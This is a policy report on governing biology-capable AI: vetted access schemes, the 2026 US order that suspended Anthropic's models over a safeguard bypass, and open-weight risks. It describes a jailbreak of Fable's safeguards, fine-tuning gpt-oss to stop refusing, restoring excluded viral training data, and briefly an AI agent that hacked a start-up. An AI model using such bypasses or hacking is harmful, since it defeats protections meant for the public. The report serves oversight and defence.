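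To apply for access, an authorised member of an organisation verifies the organisation and describes the research and intended use. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. The organisation then chooses which approved users get the model. One laboratory's approval does not cover the rest of its university. Customers may not share their credentials or build the model into a product for outsiders.

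A companion programme called Rosalind Biodefense pays for access for people who build defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early detection, screening, outbreak modelling and medical countermeasures among the uses the company wants to support. OpenAI is also giving selected American and allied government bodies access to GPT-Rosalind. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is examining whether the model can help choose better countermeasure candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen enzymes, and CEPI has access for its vaccine work.

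OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says applicants for free use must explain the problem, why AI would help, how they will work responsibly and how they will share their results. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for wide distribution. That is sensible for an outbreak model, but a team that finds a weakness in DNA screening should keep the details confidential until someone has repaired it. The programme therefore needs a way to approve projects that cannot publish everything.

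### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic releases the same model under two names with different safeguards. In September 2026 it made Claude Fable 5.1 available to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 available to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, that lets approved professionals use Mythos for research and development. Mythos's safeguards against other kinds of misuse stay on. Access began with a set of American organisations, and life scientists can now apply to use the newer Mythos 5.2.

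Fable still passes biology research questions from scientists outside the programme to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. The company's newer biology filters, however, interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than the first version did.

How much a scientist loses by not having vetted access depends on the task. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, and nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a later protein-design test in which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. For this sort of work, a scientist without vetted access may lose little from the weaker model's lower ability but more from its safeguards.

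Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access. The company has said it will run its own preclinical drug programmes, and it has built a laboratory for physical biology experiments, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, but Anthropic may still end up vetting its competitors. Refusals would be easier to trust if the company published its criteria and let applicants appeal to someone outside it.

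Google DeepMind relies more on limits for individual models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it on the company's computers, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. For its general-purpose Gemini models, Google DeepMind has so far offered trusted access to one new British institution.

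### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. It will be an independent non-profit organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its first two tasks as detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" its Gemini and specialised science models. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, will offer its models and expertise.

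*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are giving credits and access rather than cash. The lab will therefore depend on public or charitable money for staff and experiments, and on the companies for the models. The government did not name a director, a site or a start date, or say over how many years it would spend its £100 million.

A state-backed body could vet public laboratories better than a private company can, because officials know which ones work on outbreaks and can vouch for them. The company would then not have to judge each one from its website and publications. The lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. OpenAI's usual terms forbid customers from sharing their access with outsiders, so each of those agencies would need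 its own approval unless OpenAI makes an exception. The lab will be much more useful for getting access to defenders if one agreement can cover all its partners, with a named person responsible at each.

### A framework for specialised models

Companies such as OpenAI have staff to vet applicants, but university groups that build specialised biology models often lack them. Carter and Butchello wrote their framework largely for such groups, and based it on case studies of existing schemes, interviews with specialists and a workshop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published it in January 2026.

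The framework considers a tool's danger separately from the kind of access a user gets. The same tool can be open to more people as a hosted service than as a download, because the host keeps control of the model.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
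| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus that doctors use in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

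A developer first uses a list of scenarios to judge how far someone could misuse the tool. The risk level may rise if the developer trained the tool on new experimental data, if it produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello accept that a proper assessment needs specialists in weapons and biosecurity, whom many developers cannot consult. Two university groups with similar models could therefore choose different risk levels.

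The checks on users become stricter with each category. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a proper interest in the tool. To show a reason for access, the user passes a stricter identity check, such as a video call or an official document, and shows evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. To check a specific project, the developer examines funding documents and institutional oversight or speaks to a colleague who knows the plans.

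These checks are lighter than those for physical material. DNA suppliers often ask for a biosafety officer's signature before they fill a risky order, but the framework does not require one even at level 4. Carter and Butchello reason that a design on a screen still has to be made in a laboratory. They want extra oversight for models connected to laboratory robots, because the robots weaken that last barrier.

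Licences would limit what users could do with a model after downloading it. They could share a level 2 model only with other legitimate users and could not share a level 3 or 4 model. A licence will not stop someone who intends to make a biological weapon, so the developer of a level 4 model has good reason to keep the weights on its own computers.

### What vetting can catch

Vetting sounds like a way to find dangerous people. An example with invented numbers shows why it does that badly and is still useful.

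Suppose 100,000 honest scientists and 50 people with hostile plans want to use a powerful biology model. The developer asks applicants for identification, an institution and a reason for wanting access. All the scientists apply, but 40 of the hostile people do not, because they have no plausible institution or do not want to give their names. Reviewers refuse 60% of the hostile people who apply and mistakenly refuse 5% of the scientists.

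| Outcome | Hostile people | Honest scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Never apply | 40 | 0 |
| Apply and are refused | 6 | 5,000 |
| Get access | 4 | 95,000 |

The reviewers refuse 5,006 people, of whom 6, or about 1 in 830, are hostile. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that an applicant is hostile, and a developer that reported every refused applicant to the police would waste police time and harm thousands of scientists. Even if the reviewers caught 9 of the 10 hostile applicants, only about 1 refusal in 560 would be correct. If they caught 6, they could wrongly refuse no more than 6 of 100,000 honest applicants for at least half of their refusals to be correct.

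Yet the number of hostile people with access has fallen from 50 to 4. The scheme deters 40 of the other 46 and detects only 6.

Vetting also helps investigators identify an attacker. Suppose they learn which agent the attacker was working on, and the developer's records show that 200 approved users asked about it. If the attacker used the model, investigators can start with 200 named people and their institutions instead of 95,000. Without vetting, they might have only 200 disposable email addresses. The prospect of such an investigation also helps deter would-be attackers from applying.

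The weakest assumption is that 40 people stay away and give up. If they use an open-weight model or a less careful company's model instead, vetting has only changed which model they use. Vetting helps most while the vetted model can do something that no unvetted model can, so it loses its value at about the same time as the head start does. Tracing stays useful for longer, but only if the company keeps the records. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default. A biological project may take months, so a company that wanted its records to help an investigation would need to keep those of the most sensitive requests for longer.

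### The cost to university laboratories

A university group that publishes its model's weights can upload them and move on. If it vets users instead, it has to host the model, read applications and answer complaints for years, often after the student who built it has left. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, adds that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not give the same credit for a managed release. A young researcher who follows NTI's advice may therefore do more work and get less credit.

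Carter and Butchello suggest that research funders pay for computing and for shared platforms that could host many groups' models and check their users. This is probably the only realistic way to vet access to university models at levels 3 and 4. Funders could also address the credit problem by counting a well-run managed release as a research output in grant decisions. Most models would need neither measure, since NTI expects fewer tools at the higher levels.

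A hosted service can also widen access, because many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a downloaded model. Reviewers and rival groups may still need the weights to check a published result, and under the framework, that is a legitimate reason to request them.

### Foreign researchers and unequal access

Nationality is a crude way to decide who can safely be given access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Many American laboratories employ foreign scientists, so such a rule would split teams that share data and equipment. Carter and Butchello look at a person's identity, institution and purpose rather than nationality.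 A developer can check all three when the person enrols.

Access still depends heavily on where a laboratory is based. OpenAI's academic plan accepts only American universities. A laboratory elsewhere has to apply through an institution with a business agreement or apply to the biodefence programme, which takes applicants from any country. Britain has secured access for its new lab by agreement with the companies. A public-health laboratory in a poorer country may have no such agreement, although it could be the first to detect an outbreak.

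Several people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that ordinary checks for signs of legitimacy, such as a known institution, favour rich and established organisations. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge unusual applications. International bodies such as CEPI could also vouch for laboratories that they already work with. This would cost little compared with the models, and it would give more defenders access before an emergency.

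### Stolen accounts and insiders

A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and OpenAI's ban on sharing credentials will not deter someone who has stolen them. Developers can require a physical security key, limit each account to its institution's network and suspend it when its pattern of use changes. Fast suspension matters most, because a thief may need only a few sessions. Carter and Butchello note that even a simple count of requests can reveal unusual activity.

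Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. A scientist with a hostile aim can have the same kind of post and publications as any other applicant, and a government weapons programme can supply all the paperwork. The facts in Anthropic's September report on misuse were not enough to establish what the scientists it described intended, and a reviewer would have had even less information from their applications.

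Checks on a specific project help somewhat, because a second person at the institution has to know about the work. Regular review of approved users' requests can show when a project has drifted from its stated purpose, but the reviewer should not work for the organisation under review. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers will store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets and may catch a rogue employee, but it gives much less protection if the institution itself is running the harmful project. Anthropic would therefore need another arrangement for its most sensitive biology users.

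### One standard or many

Strict vetting by one company sends users to its competitors. If one developer requires a project plan and another requires only an email address, a hostile user will choose the second, much as the platform that resold access to Claude turned to more permissive models after Anthropic's bans. Many honest scientists with deadlines will do the same, so the careful company also loses revenue.

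SecureBio wants the United States to set one national standard that blocks unverified users from AI models' advanced biological capabilities by default. It describes the current system as a patchwork of corporate discretion, broad restrictions on some groups and, in some cases, open release. A government standard would also reduce the antitrust risk that competitors would face if they agreed on access rules among themselves.

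A standard could take much of its content from NTI's categories, though it would need firmer definitions than a voluntary guide. The government would have to specify which abilities count as advanced, which checks each level requires and how quickly a company must answer an applicant. It could also let scientists use one verified credential at several companies. A small laboratory would then not have to repeat the same application for each company, and a company could see at once that another had withdrawn someone's approval. But anyone who stole the credential would gain access to several models, so companies would still have to monitor activity on each account.

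Critics could reasonably object that any mistake in a single rule would affect every company. If officials set the bar too high, scientists would lose access everywhere and could not turn to a company with better judgement. Letting companies compete above a national minimum would not solve this, because the minimum itself would be too strict. A right of appeal and a yearly review of refusals would help more. American developers would have to follow the standard, but a foreign provider or anyone with downloaded weights could ignore it.

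## Stopping or withdrawing a released model

Even a careful staged release can go wrong, because testers miss problems and people find ways past safeguards after launch. The developer of a hosted model can then repair it, limit it or switch it off. The US government first forced such a decision in June 2026, when Commerce Department restrictions led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. The dispute was about hacking, but officials would face much the same choices over a model that gave dangerous help with biology.

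### The suspension

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials that Thursday. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards against hacking. In several calls with officials, Dario Amodei argued that the problem was narrow.

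A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The bar covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

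Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce regularly sends such letters to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching Chinese buyers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Those letters concern specific buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees some factual basis for the government's fears about the models but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

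### Competing accounts of the cause

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, the White House adviser, focused instead on Amodei, who he said had refused officials' request to fix the flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. Another official told Politico that the government acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

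Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results.

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offered a third explanation, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had gained access. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised this with the company. Other observers suspected a link to an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused Pentagon contract terms allowing "all lawful purposes", citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. That dispute was over how the military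 could use Anthropic's models, and Anthropic says it had let both the US government and UK AISI try to break Fable's safeguards before launch.

Both sides agree that Amodei knew about the flaw and thought it minor, but they disagree about whether he was right and whether he refused to repair it. The published evidence supports Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, including the report that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI's reported view of the safeguards does not explain the order, but if it did find a serious risk, its reasons would help explain it.

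### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Commerce had the legal power it used. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

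The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. According to the essay, however, the rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to its source code. Emergency economic powers are also a poor fit, because the main statute protects "informational materials" and the existing emergency order on foreign technology targeted imports.

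Export law would suit a biological case in one respect, since Commerce already uses these letters against weapons of mass destruction. But it applies only to foreigners, so a company that checked its users' nationality could obey an identical letter and still help an American who was planning an attack. A power to stop biological misuse has to cover every user, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

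### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

In return for the US lifting restrictions on its models, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce may reimpose the licence if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "should circumstances change", as the letter puts it (quoted by Alberto in *Fable is Back*). That last condition is so broad that Anthropic cannot know what would trigger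 a second order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for official research.

The episode also put pressure on other developers to cooperate with measures that are officially voluntary. That month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary testing in the June order. The threat may persuade reluctant developers to take part, but officials have not published a rule for when they would carry it out.

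### Earlier plans for correcting released models

Some specialists had already argued that developers and officials should plan to correct problems after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommended shifting the main effort to control models away from testing before launch. It proposed staged deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures, and recurrent authorisation, in which a model must be approved again while it is in use. The paper addressed the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes, but the measures also apply to misuse.

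The June case supports the proposals for incident handling and renewed authorisation. Thousands of hours of testing before launch did not prevent a dispute three days afterwards, and Anthropic and the government had no agreed procedure for handling it. They improvised a form of reauthorisation with the approved list of 26 June. The case is weaker evidence for live monitoring, because Amazon's researchers reported the flaw. Developers therefore also need a reliable way to receive outside warnings. Anthropic has since promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

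Amodei had proposed a stronger version two days before the order. In an essay described in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for several dangers, including biological weapons. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that these tests showed were unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, contrasts this with what he calls the "standardless export letter" that Anthropic received.

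### Who decides, and on what evidence

SecureBio leaves open who should be able to declare that a model has crossed a dangerous biological threshold. In June the Commerce Secretary filled that role. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the law requires for newly controlled technologies.

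DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up. According to CyberScoop, which published an opinion article against the bill, it would let CISA order leading developers to include ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. CISA is a cybersecurity agency and would be a poor judge of virology. For biology, CAISI could make the technical finding and the health secretary could sign the order, so that one named person is responsible for it and a separate body supplies the evidence.

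The evidence should show what the flaw adds to an attacker's abilities, since almost every safeguard has some flaw. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a way past safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it makes possible
- how much effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
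- how easily other people could find or obtain it

The scale is designed for hacking, and the third point would need rewriting for biology. A flaw that works at the first attempt may let a hacker attack the same day, but someone who gets dangerous biological advice still faces months of laboratory work. That delay gives officials time to check a report. They could limit the affected biology functions for a few days based on one credible warning. Before extending the limits or withdrawing the whole model, they could be required to produce a written finding that includes results from comparable models.

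### Choosing a response that fits

| Response | When it fits | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Change a filter | People can get one kind of dangerous help | Some harmless answers |
| Remove a feature | The danger comes from a connected tool, such as design software | That tool |
| Limit users | The ability is dangerous in public but useful to vetted scientists | Access, until they pass vetting |
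| Withdraw the model | Many kinds of dangerous help are available and no smaller step works in time | The whole model |

In June the government and Anthropic took these steps in almost the reverse order, starting with a full withdrawal, then restoring access to selected users, and finally changing the filter. Fable already had a way to send risky requests to an older model. Temporarily sending the disputed requests there too would have spared most users, even if, as officials might argue, they could not trust a smaller repair until they had tested it.

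Smaller steps are also easier to reverse than withdrawing a whole model, whose return may require negotiation. Anthropic relaxed its biology filters in August after too many ordinary health questions had triggered them.

### Notice, appeal and return

British hospitals and researchers were using Fable when it went offline, according to the MP Al Carns. Many organisations build models into their software, so a withdrawal can break a system whose users don't know which model it runs on. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every place their software relies on a model and check what it falls back on if that model is unavailable. A hospital could do this in advance, and developers could keep a list of health customers to call first.

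When a model could help make biological weapons, early notice of its withdrawal also gives attackers a reason to hurry. Officials can avoid most of this risk by having the developer block the dangerous function immediately and giving hospitals a day or two's notice before withdrawing the rest of the model. Few hospitals need functions dangerous enough to justify an emergency order.

Appeals have to be quick to be useful. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. In a biological case, the evidence might be classified or too dangerous to publish, so an ordinary court could struggle to examine it in public. A small standing panel of judges and scientists with security clearances could review an order within days, hear from the developer and a representative of its users, and publish its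 decision without the technical details.

An order should state from the start what the developer must fix, who will test the fix and when the order expires. Anthropic received no written details of the problem and had to work out with officials what would satisfy them. An expiry date would force the government to justify the order again if it wanted to extend it, and the panel could grant a short extension if testers needed more time. Outbreak laboratories should regain access before the general public, as the approved organisations did with Mythos.

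### What a withdrawal cannot undo

Anyone who obtained dangerous advice while a model was online still has it after the model is withdrawn. The company's records may show who asked for it, so a withdrawal order should also require the company to keep those records. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove weights that people have already downloaded, and a determined user may switch to another company's model.

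Much of the harm from a withdrawal falls on customers abroad, who have no say in the decision. After the June order, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity that someone else can unplug. The problem would be more urgent for a foreign laboratory that lost its best model during an outbreak. Governments that fear this will fund models that Washington cannot switch off. Bans based on nationality also exclude the developer's own foreign staff, who could otherwise help with the repair.

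Harsh use of the power may also make companies share less information. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. A firm in Amazon's position might also hesitate to report a flaw if doing so could shut down a supplier that its own customers use. Hersman thinks trust between the government and AI companies has been low since the case. Handling a biological warning may depend on that trust, because official testers would often need the developer's help to confirm the warning.

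### The case for keeping the power

Without this power, officials can only try to persuade a developer that there is a problem. Anthropic was confident in June that it was right, and it may well have been, but a developer could be just as confident and be wrong about a biological risk. Even in its statement protesting the order, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

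Withdrawing a model also has more time to take effect against an attempt to make a biological weapon than against hacking. Losing the model partway through the laboratory work could end the attempt, particularly for a novice who relied on it to explain each failure. Suspending a hosted model by mistake does mostly temporary harm, though a long suspension could do lasting harm to patients.

Officials are also likely to act in an emergency even if no suitable law exists. In June they stretched export rules to cover a chatbot, and Lawfare warns that later cases will be harder to improvise a response to and could provoke greater overreach. It notes that Kevin Hassett, then the director of the National Economic Council, had already floated requiring developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must do for drugs. A narrow emergency power, with a named official and a time limit,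 would restrict the government more than the present arrangement does.

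## Open-weight models and specialised biology models

Anthropic was able to take Fable offline in June 2026 because nobody else had the model's weights. If the company had published them, the Commerce Department's order would have shut down Anthropic's copy but not the copies other people had downloaded.

Other controls on hosted models fail for the same reason. A monitoring team cannot see what users ask a model running on the users' own computers. Vetting users achieves little when anyone who has the weights can pass them on. The developer can publish a better filter, but an attacker will not install it. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further for their own purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened, often without standard tests detecting it.

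Intermediaries keep a little control over open-weight models. Companies that host the models can filter their users' requests, and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can remove a model's page. Both measures make misuse less convenient for someone without technical skill or suitable hardware, but neither affects the copies people already have.

### A decision the developer makes once

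A developer that publishes a model's weights has to get the decision right before release and allow for what others may add later, such as further training, new data or better tools.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) relates this to Collingridge's dilemma. People can steer a technology early on, when they know little about its effects, but they have less control by the time they know more. The paper uses the term "embargo window" for the period between a developer's discovery of a worrying ability and the model's wide release. It argues that the window should close when specified work is finished, such as an audit or an update to DNA screening software. It considers the June order's 30 days a poor guide to whether biological defences are ready. A fixed deadline would be especially risky for open weights, because nobody could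 reopen the window if the work turned out to be incomplete.

### How far open models are behind

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are unpublished, by an average of four months since January.

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that model. The lag for each day is the time since that date, and the average lag is four months.

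For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. These scores have wide margins of error, so Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the comparison. This rule favours open models, and the average lag would be six months if Epoch required a strictly higher score.

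Epoch thinks that even its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their best closed models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that Epoch and CAISI both test models in simple, standard setups, without the programming software that the models learned to use in training.

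None of these figures measures biology separately, and the lag varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking. One result from 2025 suggests a shorter lag in biology. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, after special training, did about as well on SecureBio's biology tests as the company's closed model o3, released less than four months earlier. But both models come from one company, so the result is weak evidence of how fast competitors catch up. For specialised biology models there may be no lag, because a university group can publish the most capable model of its kind as soon as it is finished.

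A health agency planning around a head start for defenders should therefore treat four months as a rough guide. CAISI could help by resuming its public reports and covering biological results for new open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could turn the model into, because ordinary safety tests measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which matters little once users can remove the refusals.

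OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether someone could train the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They made one version of the model that almost never refused requests, and trained another to be as good as possible at biology.

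On OpenAI's own tests, the biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and lower on everything else. OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. The biology version was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most tests, at least one of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the biology version beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, and the company published the weights.

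This is much better evidence than a refusal rate. If anything, the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same special training. But the evidence shows only what OpenAI could do in 2025, and attackers can keep improving the same weights for years with newer methods.

OpenAI's second question also has a weakness when developers use it alone, because small increases can add up. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points above the best open model so far. Each can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet together they raise the best open score by 30 points. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit, such as the High threshold in OpenAI's first question.

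Other developers don't have to run such a test. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its Llama 4 models with open weights in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. Smaller developers may lack the money or specialists to run the worst-case test, so a public testing body could run it for them.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can also try to make a model that has little dangerous knowledge to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this at UK AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had filtered out documents about dual-use biology.

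The strictest filter removed about 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of built-in protection. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, so the extra computing is not a serious obstacle.

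However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. Adding another safeguard helped against this, but no defence the researchers tested withstood a combination of attacks. Their models were also small, and they trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the four-choice questions correctly. The results may not hold for a much larger model, which might work out the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

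OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as would be expected from its general ability. The two results are compatible because a model may learn a fact nearly as well from half the documents that mention it, so removing almost all of them probably has a much larger effect than removing half.

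Developers of specialised biology models have also excluded data from training. Evo 2's developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. The protein model ESM3 also did worse on virus-related tasks when its developers excluded viral proteins.

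Other researchers later restored some of the data excluded from Evo 2's training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of their group trained the published model on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Excluding data therefore offers limited protection when the data are public, because anyone with the skills can put them back. The experiment does not show that the model could design a dangerous virus.

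*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt exclusion would prevent much, even if nobody reversed it, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. But the losses in Evo 2 and ESM3 suggest that exclusion does have an effect. It is best used to make misuse harder, and developers should not treat it as proof that a model is safe to publish.

### Partial openness

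*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that developers should open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. It rejects a simple choice between publishing the weights and keeping them secret.

Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as biomedical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records. Others could use the model in a sandbox, where they could run experiments without getting the weights. NTI's framework for managed access applies similar distinctions to biology tools.

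Restricted downloads work only if every recipient keeps the weights safe. Suppose a developer gives them to 200 laboratories, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a copy through theft or carelessness. The chance that all 200 avoid a leak for a year is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 20 laboratories, it is about 82%. Developers should therefore keep the list of recipients short and offer everyone else a sandbox.

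A licence can't replace these precautions. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues mention methods that might eventually build protection into the weights, but consider them early-stage. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

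### Why computing thresholds miss small models

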